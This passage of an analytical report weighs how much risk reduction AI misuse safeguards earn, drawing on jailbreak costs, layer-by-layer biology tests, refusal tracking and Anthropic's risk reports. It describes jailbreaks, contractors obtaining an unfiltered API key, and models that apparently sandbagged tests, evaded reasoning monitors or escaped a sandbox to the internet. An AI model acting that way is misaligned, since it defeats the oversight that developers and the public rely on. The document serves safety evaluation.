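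The problem is worst in biology, where the grading software missed a third of the true jailbreaks, so even a variant that worked on every goal would score about 67% on average. This may be part of the reason the random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models. It can't be the whole reason, since the expert-built variants produced ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, the previous Grok model. The one-third estimate rests on only 60 biology answers, and the true share of misses could be anywhere from 23% to 46%.

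Input screening is another possible explanation. Grok 4.5's interface blocked over 80% of plain biology requests before the model could answer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's blocked nearly all of them. Neither blocked any cyber requests. But chemistry was Grok 4.5's cheapest domain to break even though its interface blocked 39% of chemistry requests. Screening that stops plain requests therefore doesn't always stop disguised ones.

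The grader probably isn't missing many jailbreaks of the stronger models. The red-teamers checked 100 randomly chosen attempts on each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review found no successes.

FAR.AI did not check whether the jailbroken answers were accurate. It cites recent research suggesting that the jailbreak tax disappears as models become more capable, so a developer shouldn't count on the tax to make up for a cheap jailbreak.

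### When attackers can switch models

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". If Claude Fable 5 refuses a request, the user can try Grok 4.5 instead. Whether this reduces the credit for Claude Fable 5's safeguards depends on which risk the estimate covers.

If the estimate covers harm done with Claude Fable 5, the credit stays the same, because an attack planned with Grok 4.5 belongs in xAI's estimate. If it covers the total harm from AI misuse, the credit falls with the share of the lost help that attackers recover elsewhere:

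credit for total risk = credit for the model × (1 − share recovered)

| Share of the lost help that attackers recover | Credit for total risk, if the model's own credit is 99% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% |

The share depends on how many people switch and how capable the other model is. For cyber attacks, the gap in capability may be small. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities, xAI reports 80.4% for Grok 4.5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both without safeguards. The figures come from different companies' tests, and one benchmark can't show that two models are equally useful to an attacker. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards may do little to reduce total risk as long as a model of similar ability costs about $206 to jailbreak.

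In biology, FAR.AI's results give less reason to expect attackers to switch between these four models, but attackers have other options. FAR.AI used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights are public, to write most of its harmful goals and to produce the sample answers for its grader. Those answers might not be good enough for a real attack, but they show that at least one capable model can be made to answer.

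A developer might argue that it needs less credit because of the weaker models. Suppose its model would add a risk of 1 in 100 a year if it were the only one available, but a rival model with broken safeguards already provides 90% of the same help. The developer's model then adds only 1 in 1,000, and the credit required for a threshold of 1 in 10,000 falls from 99% to 90%. This holds only while the rival's safeguards stay broken. If the rival's developer repairs them, the original risk returns, and safeguards with 90% credit leave a risk ten times the threshold.

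Switching also raises the risk from the weaker model. If refusals by other models bring it 50% more attackers, an unmitigated risk of 1 in 100 becomes 1.5 in 100, and the required credit rises from 99% to 99.3%. A developer that estimates attempts from its own past misuse reports could miss this increase, because it would begin when a competitor improved its safeguards.

The weakest model's position can change within weeks. Grok 4.5 had none of the biology jailbreaks that expert-built variants had found in Grok 4.3, but it had about as many jailbreaks or more in the other four domains. xAI then reported that Grok 4.6's compliance under its standard jailbreaks had fallen from 0.73% to 0.04%, but that its compliance on StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, had risen from 1.5% to 3.9%. FAR.AI's July tests predate Grok 4.6, so they can't show whether it costs more to break.

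## GPT-6.2 Astra: testing each layer of safeguards separately

FAR.AI and most other outside testers attack the version of a model that customers use, so when a request fails, they often can't tell which safeguard stopped it. According to LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, a developer's various filters all appear from outside as one API-level block, which is a refusal by the service that runs the model, not by the model itself.

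To measure what one layer contributes, a tester needs versions of the system with other layers switched off. OpenAI gave SecureBio such versions of its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before releasing the model on 17 November 2026.

### What SecureBio tested

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares variants of the same underlying model that have different safeguards. SecureBio received access on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It published a summary on 2 December.

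The table shows how the variants responded to one high-risk task, Advanced Screening Evasion, which tests whether an AI agent can get past the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders. A model that helps with this task therefore also weakens a safeguard outside AI.

| Variant | What it isolates | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| "Railfree": no biological safeguards in the model or around it | The model's capability, for estimating unmitigated risk | 0% |
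| Classifiers off, early version | The model's own refusals | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, revised version | The model's own refusals after OpenAI's changes | 100% |
| Full production safeguards, three configurations | The whole system, as customers get it | 100% |

The railfree variant scored 69.8% on the task, so the model could do much of what the safeguards were supposed to prevent. GPT-6 Astra, the previous flagship, had scored 72.8% without safeguards, which means the need for safeguards was about the same. But GPT-6.2 Astra's own refusals had almost disappeared, whereas in earlier pre-release tests with classifiers off, including those of GPT-6 Astra, the models had refused every request.

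OpenAI supplied the revised variant after SecureBio reported the problem. SecureBio's summary gives no cause for the missing refusals, and it's unclear whether OpenAI already knew about them.

The 2.1% slightly understates the early version's protection, because in some cases the model replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and then kept helping. SecureBio notes that this can reduce the direct risk, but that the help could still transfer to harmful inputs. The revised version's 100% may overstate its protection, because OpenAI knew which task the model had failed. A new high-risk task would give stronger evidence that the refusals had returned in general.

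SecureBio's list has no variant with classifiers on and the model's refusals removed. Testing one would measure the classifiers alone, similar to how Anthropic replayed its red teamers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. LatchBio similarly tested publicly available classifiers without a model, on 33 red-team problems and 40 routine research tasks. The production variants of GPT-6.2 Astra come close to such a test on the screening task, because system-level blocks accounted for all of their refusals. For the same reason, their results don't show what the model would have done if a request had reached it.

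### Credit for a layer that is missing

If SecureBio had tested only the production variants, it would have found 100% refusals in both rounds. The difference between the early and revised versions matters only to people who don't face the classifiers, which SecureBio says can happen either because an attacker gets past them with a jailbreak or because the developer switches them off for customers with trusted access.

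Suppose one attacker in ten gets past the classifiers. The early version would then refuse only 2.1% of that attacker's requests on this task, leaving about 9.8% of the unmitigated risk, for a credit of about 90%. The revised version would get 100% credit, provided the jailbreak didn't also defeat the model's refusals. If the threshold requires 99% credit, the early version would leave almost ten times the permitted risk, even though the whole system had a perfect score.

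OpenAI's tests of earlier models wouldn't have corrected this. GPT-6 Astra refused everything with its classifiers off, GPT-6.2 Astra was a similar model, and the complete system still blocked every request. From these facts, a developer could have wrongly concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra's own refusals still worked. The credit for a layer therefore has to come from a test of that layer on the model that the developer intends to release.

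OpenAI disabled the biological filtering throughout SecureBio's April 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5. The results can support an estimate of what the model knows and how often it refuses, but not of how much the filters reduce risk.

The model's ability to recognise tests complicates both kinds of measurement. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. Based on uneven results, the blogger thezvi suspects in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model recognised some biology tests and, deliberately or not, did worse on them as a result. If he is right, the tests understate the unmitigated risk, and the safeguards need more credit.

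### OpenAI's account of its layers

The day after the release, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes four layers of protection and argues that if one fails, the others can prevent harm, limit it or alert the staff. During training, OpenAI relies more on monitoring and sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment with restricted access). As more people gain access, it relies more on alignment (training the model to behave as intended) and system-level controls. At each stage, it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient.

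The post has more evidence on sandboxing than on misuse. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape the sandboxes or reach the internet, which is a form of adaptive testing. The sandboxes have also failed in practice. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, reports that a model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September and that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI can now stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction. These measures mainly address what a model might do on its own, so they can't be credited with reducing the risk from a customer who wants help with a weapon.

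The evidence on monitoring is mixed. OpenAI tests how reliably its monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Its system card, the document of test results published with a release, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did in some tests. As with refusals, a monitor's record on the older model is therefore a poor basis for giving it credit on the newer one.

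OpenAI's published refusal rate is for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) covers that model's cyber safeguards and lists model refusals, classifiers and offline detection as separate layers. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it let through about a fifth as many. The system card for GPT-6.2 then reported "regressions in jailbreak resistance", which led OpenAI to adjust the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models. This may or may not be the problem that SecureBio found, since failing to refuse a request is different from refusing it until a jailbreak is used.

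OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated red teaming. The tests with old jailbreaks are static, so they can reveal only whether a known weakness has returned. OpenAI trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as high risk. If the system fails to flag an attacker, the model will also refuse fewer of that attacker's requests, so the refusals and the flagging don't fail independently.

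OpenAI explains why it uses several layers of safeguards but gives little information that outsiders could use to calculate the credit for each. The most informative result on GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards comes from SecureBio's comparison, which covers refusals on one task. The classifiers' 100% result on that task is also static.

### Refusal rates that change after release

Even a test of the right model can go out of date, because developers change safeguards without releasing a new model. SecureBio tracks these changes with BioTIER, its benchmark of biology refusals. Specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts. A model should refuse 398 of them when they come from the general public, and answer the other 144.

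*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. It counted API-level blocks as refusals. For all other responses, three smaller models voted on whether the answer contained what the user had asked for, and they were unanimous about 96% of the time. Refusal rates on the high-risk prompts ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%.

In July 2026 the team retested four models from its May test, using the same prompts and grading. SecureBio began running the benchmark regularly that autumn, according to its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). The table adds the autumn result for Grok 4.7 and shows the share of high-risk prompts each model answered, since this is the result that matters for residual risk.

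| Model | Period | Refused | Answered | Change in share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% → 73.5% | 54.5% → 26.5% | halved |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% → 52.3% | 32.8% → 47.7% | up by 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% → 68.0% | 19.8% → 32.0% | up by 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% → 95.0% | 5.1% → 5.0% | almost none |
| Grok 4.7 | October to November | 88.5% → about 80% | 11.5% → about 20% | up by about 74% |

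Random variation is unlikely to explain the large changes, since the same procedure gave almost identical results for Claude Opus 4.8. In May, all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals came from the model itself, but by July almost all were API-level blocks. SecureBio infers that Google added or tightened a system-level safeguard. It also attributes the fall for Grok 4.7 to a change in API-level blocks.

Changes can also affect the model's own refusals. LatchBio found that a later version of Grok 4.6 did much better on LatchBio's benchmark than the versions it had tested earlier. A customer who requested "Grok 4.6" on two dates could therefore have faced different safeguards.

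BioTIER's results are only a rough guide to how much credit safeguards deserve. Marshall and colleagues used single prompts without jailbreaks, and they treat the share answered as an upper limit on access to information, not a measure of uplift. The four models that refused most often, all versions of Claude, refused 94% to 96% of the high-risk prompts overall but answered up to 83% of those on one theme. On that theme, even the best refusal rates would support little credit. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a 66% refusal rate for that model, which is a reason not to assume that the earlier OpenAI models' perfect record on screening evasion extends to biology in general.

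### How long a measured credit stays valid

A pre-release test measures a safeguard over a few days, but estimates usually give the risk for a year. The developer therefore has to assume that the safeguard will stay as effective, or that someone will notice when it gets worse.

Suppose a safeguard starts the year with 99% credit and a change reduces this to 90%. If attempts are spread evenly over the year, the result depends on how long the fault lasts:

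| Time until the developer restores the safeguard | Average credit for the year | Residual risk compared with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 98.25% | 1.75 times |
| 3 months | 96.75% | 3.25 times |
| 12 months | 90% | 10 times |

A month at 90% raises the year's residual risk by three quarters. The effect is larger if attackers notice the weakness and concentrate their attempts in that month, and smaller if an attack needs answers over a longer period.

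The drop in Grok 4.7's refusal rate is a realistic example for this calculation. If its safeguards were credited with reducing risk by the refusal rate, and the unmitigated risk were 1 in 2,000 a year, the residual risk in early October would have been about 0.6 in 10,000 a year. At an 80% refusal rate it would be 1 in 10,000, so the margin below that threshold would have disappeared in a month.

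Credit for a layer should lapse whenever the developer changes the model, the classifiers or their cut-off scores. These results don't support a fixed expiry date, since Claude Opus 4.8 held steady while three other models changed substantially over the same period. The developer knows when it has made a change and can repeat the test. Outsiders usually don't know, so they have to retest on a schedule, and a monthly schedule can miss a change that lasts a week.

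Developers also have a reason to loosen safeguards, because strict ones block legitimate work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tighter limits made the GPT-6.2 models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity tasks. In biology, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the BioTIER prompts that a model should answer on 29 October 2026. A week later it answered 56.7%, while its refusal rate on high-risk prompts stayed near 99%.

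BioTIER's results suggest that Anthropic made the model more useful with almost no loss of safety. But the benchmark contains no jailbreaks, and a classifier that blocks fewer borderline requests may also miss more disguised ones. Anthropic would need a new red-team test to support any credit it had based on attacks on the stricter classifiers, even though the refusal rate had barely changed.

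## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports: safeguards credited but not running

Outside testers such as SecureBio examine a model through the access its developer gives them. An estimate of total risk must also cover the other routes through which staff, contractors and partners use the model. Anthropic attempted such an estimate twice in 2026, for all its models together. Its February report relied mainly on classifiers to keep dangerous biological information from users. Its August report disclosed that the classifiers had not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, which amounted to about 133 million exchanges.

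Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under a new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. On its policy page, Anthropic says Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But the February report gives its conclusions in words rather than numbers, rating the risk that Anthropic's models help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible".

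### How the February report reaches its rating

Anthropic first sets aside its weaker models, such as Claude Sonnet 4. It keeps them under lighter protections because it thinks they would be little help to an attacker even without safeguards, so it doesn't need to credit safeguards when estimating their risk.

Anthropic can't argue this way for its stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable at the time. In one trial, people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Everyone still made critical errors, and Anthropic didn't repeat the trial with Opus 4.6. Anthropic considers the risk from these models highly uncertain, so its rating depends on the safeguards.

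Most of the protection against misuse comes from the classifiers. Anthropic also pays up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, in a bounty programme with more than 100 active participants a month. It hires companies to search the dark web for jailbreaks and for leaked API keys, the codes that let software use a model. Engineers fix the weaknesses that turn up, and security controls protect the model weights from most thieves. Anthropic had also planned to run slower, more powerful classifiers over past conversations, but gave this a lower priority because the results weren't useful enough.

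Some customers use the models without the classifiers. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people were also exempt. US government users with security clearances have a separate version that doesn't need classifiers.

As in 2025, Anthropic assumes that an attacker needs sustained help, so it worries most about jailbreaks that work across the whole domain and leave the answers detailed and correct. It ranks jailbreaks lower if they work only briefly or make the answers much worse.

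Anthropic admits it has no confident view on whether someone could get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thezvi objects that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems, which a single conversation could solve.

The evidence on jailbreaks consists mostly of failures to find them. From May 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak for its classifiers, and the companies searching private forums for it found none there. Anthropic concedes that they may not have gotten into the right forums. Bounty hunters and outside red teams did find jailbreaks, and Anthropic had fixed all but the latest, though more slowly than it had hoped. It doesn't say how long the fixes took.

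The number of days a jailbreak takes to fix matters even if jailbreaks are rarely available. In the earlier worked example, credit was over 99% if jailbreaks were available on one random day in ten and the novice couldn't stockpile answers. If the same 36 days a year come in a single stretch because one jailbreak takes that long to fix, credit falls to about 87%, since a novice who starts at the right time can finish before the fix.

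### Credit without a number

Anthropic lists several ways an attacker could get sustained help despite the safeguards, and assesses each one in words. A reader would need a number for each of them to calculate how much credit the safeguards get.

| Route | Judgement in February | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly known universal jailbreak | Rare | Share of attempts that could use one, and for how long |
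| Jailbreak the attacker finds | Plausible, but red teams find few | Share of attackers who would find one before giving up |
| Jailbreak the attacker buys | Unlikely | Share of attackers who could buy one |
| Exempted account or stolen key | Unlikely, though not implausible | Chance of passing the vetting or stealing a key |
| Stolen model weights | Very challenging for most attackers | Chance of a theft per year, and of wider release |
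| Harmless-looking questions | Unlikely | Share of the model's help that permitted answers provide |

If no attacker uses more than one route, the residual risk is the sum of the risk that gets through each route. "Unlikely" could reasonably mean that each of the six routes lets through 0.1%, 2% or 5% of the unmitigated risk, which would make the credit 99.4%, 88% or 70%, respectively.

If the unmitigated risk is 1 in 100 a year and the threshold is 1 in 10,000, the six routes together can let through at most 1% of the risk, an average of about 1 in 600 each. Anthropic's evidence doesn't establish a rate that low for any of them. Anthropic also redacted one route for public safety reasons, so an outsider can't be sure how many there are.

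The final rating isn't numerical either, and thezvi doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions. Anthropic also applies its rating both to the risk its models add beyond that from other companies' models and to the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Because attackers can switch models, safeguards should get different amounts of credit for each.

Anthropic has used more explicit methods for other risks. Its August report divides the risk from misaligned models into the chance that the problem occurs, the harm if it does, and the share of that harm left unmitigated. That share is one minus the credit given to safeguards, though the report rates it in words, not numbers. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a LessWrong post, notes that the analysis of chemical and biological weapons is less formal.

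The August report does give figures for novel weapons made by well-resourced groups. According to thezvi, Anthropic puts the chance that each group tries at 1% to 10%, the chance of success at 1% to 10%, and the chance that the weapon is then used at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these ranges for ten groups gives the total risk Anthropic cites, from as low as 1 in 20,000 per decade to 1 in 50, which it treats as a high estimate. thezvi considers several of the inputs too low. None of the three inputs is a factor for safeguards, so a reader can dispute Anthropic's view of the attackers in numbers but not its view of the classifiers.

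### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which covers events up to 15 July, describes a gap in its biological safeguards. Anthropic first released models with blocking biological classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers ran on none of the traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes the report's account.

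The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off blocking and stopped the system from recording requests that the classifiers would have flagged, so nobody at Anthropic could have noticed the problem by reading the logs.

About 50,000 people had access, about five times the number of commercial exemptions disclosed in February, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors lacked screening that could stop even "CB-1 threat actors", the less sophisticated attackers covered by Anthropic's rating for known weapons. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job at a vendor before April 2026, for example as a red teamer.

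The gap had been open for about nine months when Anthropic published the February report. The company's coverage checks missed the gap because they didn't include the human feedback platforms. Anthropic regularly sent identical test prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to verify that all three blocked the same content. This is a good test, since it would also catch a platform running an outdated classifier. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't considered the human feedback platforms a risk surface.

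According to a footnote in the February report, if the classifiers on answers went down and the models answered harmful requests, Anthropic would treat this as similar to, "although worse than", a period when a universal jailbreak was available. For the contractors, the failure lasted eleven months, so the classifiers deserve no credit for that traffic, however well they had done in red-team tests.

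Contractors also got round the controls deliberately. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few of them had used a flaw in a data-labelling platform to obtain an API key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological classifiers. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. In February it had judged that an attacker was unlikely to exploit a trusted customer's access, for example with a stolen key. The contractors weren't trusted customers with exemptions, but they got what such an attacker would have got, access to a capable model without classifiers.

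### The corrected rating

Anthropic now rates the risk from known weapons as low. The French technology site Clubic, in *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026), gives the new wording as "low but not negligible". Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk in February from very low to low.

The models of February 2026 were as capable in August as when Anthropic first rated them, and the number of potential attackers in February hadn't changed. If Anthropic's view of the threat also stayed the same, the correction from "very low" to "low" is entirely a reduction in the credit given to safeguards. With hypothetical values of 1 in 100 a year for the unmitigated risk, 1 in 10,000 for "very low" and 1 in 1,000 for "low", the credit falls from 99% to 90%. Any other values would also imply a reduction, as long as "low" is higher than "very low".

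### Was the added risk small?

Anthropic says the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, mainly because a review of the contractors' conversations found no clearly concerning misuse and because most conversations were short, whereas a weapons project would need sustained help.

For the review, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts:

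| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not stated |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All |

Staff found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmful and legitimate uses. That is reassuring about the 62, but less reassuring about the red-teaming transcripts, because a red-teaming job is the one Anthropic names as a way in for an attacker, and it provides an excuse for asking dangerous questions. Even a careful reader may be unable to tell an attacker's questions from those of a colleague paid to ask them. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged transcripts and none was concerning, up to about 34 of the 378 could still have been, at 95% confidence.

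The result also depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could measure this with the red-teaming exercises, since it knows which ones involved harmful biology and can count how many of those Sonnet 5 flagged. The review covered what people wrote, so it could have missed a harmless-looking question that got a dangerous answer. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes a later Anthropic report, which identified about 35 potentially concerning biology research efforts in 30 days of activity. Some users had hidden the purpose of their research, which shows that concerning requests can look like ordinary science. The number can't be compared directly with the contractors' handful, because the users were working scientists, not novices, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether they intended harm.

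The argument from short conversations is weaker than it seems because a person can spread a long project over many of them. On average, each contractor had about 2,660 exchanges with the models, more than 26 times the 100 answers needed in the worked example. To rule out a project spread out in this way, Anthropic would have to group the conversations by person and look for related biology questions over weeks.

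Anthropic makes the same point elsewhere in the August report. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a security blog, summarises Anthropic's argument for keeping customers' data for 30 days, which is that each request in a weapons project may look harmless on its own, and the purpose may be clear only when the requests are seen together. If this is true of customers, it is also true of contractors, and a review that judges transcripts one at a time could miss such a project.

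A better reason to think the gap did little harm is that very few people want to commit mass murder. At the MOCET estimate's rate of 30 mass murders a year among 7.5 billion people, a random group of 50,000 has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing one such person in a given year. Most would-be attackers would also fail. Contractors aren't a random group, because an attacker could apply for the job to get access, but they would have had to know or guess that the models there were less protected.

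Anthropic is probably right that no one used the gap to build a weapon. But this conclusion depends mostly on attackers being rare, and the estimate of unmitigated risk already accounts for that. The rarity of attackers can't also count as credit for the safeguards. If attackers are rare, the risk on those platforms was low even though no classifiers were running.

### Evidence that a safeguard is running

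Crediting a safeguard requires evidence that it works where it runs and that it runs everywhere the model does. Anthropic had done thousands of hours of red teaming to test whether its classifiers worked, but its evidence that they ran everywhere was a comparison of three platforms. The residual risk can't be lower than the risk from unprotected routes, so more red teaming of the classifiers would not have made the February rating more accurate.

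The share of traffic that a safeguard covers is a poor measure of how well it protects against misuse. The contractors' 133 million exchanges may have been a small part of all use of Claude, but attackers can choose which platform to use. A gap they don't know about matters roughly in proportion to the share of attackers who happen to be on that platform, but once they know about it, it could matter as much as having no safeguards at all.

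Exemptions that the developer chooses to grant are also gaps in coverage. The August report considers whether an outsider could hijack an exempted customer's AI agent by prompt injection and use it for weapons work. According to rud.is, Anthropic thinks this is extremely unlikely, partly because criminals would already be hijacking agents on a large scale to get free computing if it were practical. The absence of such hijacking is some evidence that it is hard to do on a large scale, but weaker evidence that it would be hard for an attacker who needs only one agent for a few weeks and doesn't care about profit.

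Several checks could have found the contractor gap sooner. A developer can list every route to its models, including internal ones, and send prompts that should be blocked through each. It can also compare the number of model answers with the number of recorded classifier decisions. On the feedback platforms, this would have shown millions of answers and no decisions. The lack of flags was also suspicious, because red teamers were asking harmful questions there, and Sonnet 5 later flagged hundreds of their transcripts.

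Anthropic concluded that the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. Other failures in the August report support this. An employee's agent started further agents on a sensitive computing cluster without monitoring or permission checks, and staff noticed only after one of them had deleted many jobs. According to thezvi, a filter that should have kept certain transcripts out of the training data was misconfigured for several generations of models before anyone noticed. These safeguards protect against different risks, but they all failed unnoticed and for reasons unrelated to how well they worked in tests.

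Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company later extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most capable models as agents, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These measures address failures like the one on the computing cluster, but they don't show that the biological classifiers now run on every route used by contractors, customers and partners.

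Outsiders have little opportunity to check. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the February report's section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, but its review didn't cover chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an external review of a Risk Report but hadn't done so for the August one. Even a thorough reviewer of the February argument might have missed the gap without a list of all the routes to the models. The Next Web adds that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so the absence of reported gaps at other companies is no evidence that their coverage is better.

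Anthropic could review the contractors' conversations afterward because it had stored them. Under its agreements with some customers, Anthropic stores none of their data. If a setting had switched off the classifiers for those customers instead, Sonnet 5 would have had no conversations to read.

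## The recall of Claude Fable 5: two judgements of the same safeguards

Anthropic itself lowered the credit for its biological safeguards. Two months earlier, in June 2026, the US government had in effect lowered the credit for the company's cyber safeguards, over Anthropic's objections. The two sides disagreed about how much could be concluded from a single jailbreak.

### From launch to return

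On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while only a small group of vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), less than three months earlier Anthropic had believed that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

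In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. Classifiers screened for cyber attacks, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. When a classifier blocked a request, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

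Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way past the cyber safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy stressed he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading companies' models, not only Anthropic's.

The next day, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in three calls that they had misunderstood the problem. That evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

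On 26 June Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique that Amazon reported. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the order, that thousands of hours of red teaming by the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had found no universal jailbreak. The company had said at launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable, and it argued that recalling a model over such a jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to every company.

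Anthropic also argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit produced the same demonstration.

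The company's third argument was that the jailbreak had reached only requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. After the return, Anthropic published the four categories into which the classifiers sort cyber requests:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
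| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing security updates | Allow, though the classifiers block some by mistake |

The blocked requests in the last two rows make up most of what Anthropic calls the safety margin. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers then unlocks requests in the margin but not the dangerous ones.

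A larger margin also blocks more harmless requests. In an invented example, 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful. With a small margin, the classifiers miss 2% of the harmful requests and block 1% of the others. With a large margin, they miss 0.5% and block 5%. For every 100,000 requests, the larger margin stops 1.5 more harmful ones and about 4,000 more harmless ones. If credit equalled the share of harmful requests blocked, it would rise from 98% to 99.5%.

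A safeguard should lose almost no credit for a bypass that stays inside the margin. The vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers found seem to fall inside it, provided other models can find them too. The exploit code fits less well because exploit development is in the high-risk category, so Anthropic's claim that the code was harmless depends on the comparison with other models, not on the category of the request.

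Outside opinion largely favoured Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. Kahn (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, examined the finding and thought the bypass was easy, but that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

### The government's case

The public record of the government's reasoning consists mainly of one letter and officials' remarks to journalists. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report, found no explanation in the letter of why the restrictions were necessary. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report on the same letter, found that Lutnick had noted a risk of the models' use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries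 of concern. Mondaq's legal analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), helps to reconcile the two reports. Lutnick cited the risk of diversion as one of the letter's two legal grounds, without describing a particular case.

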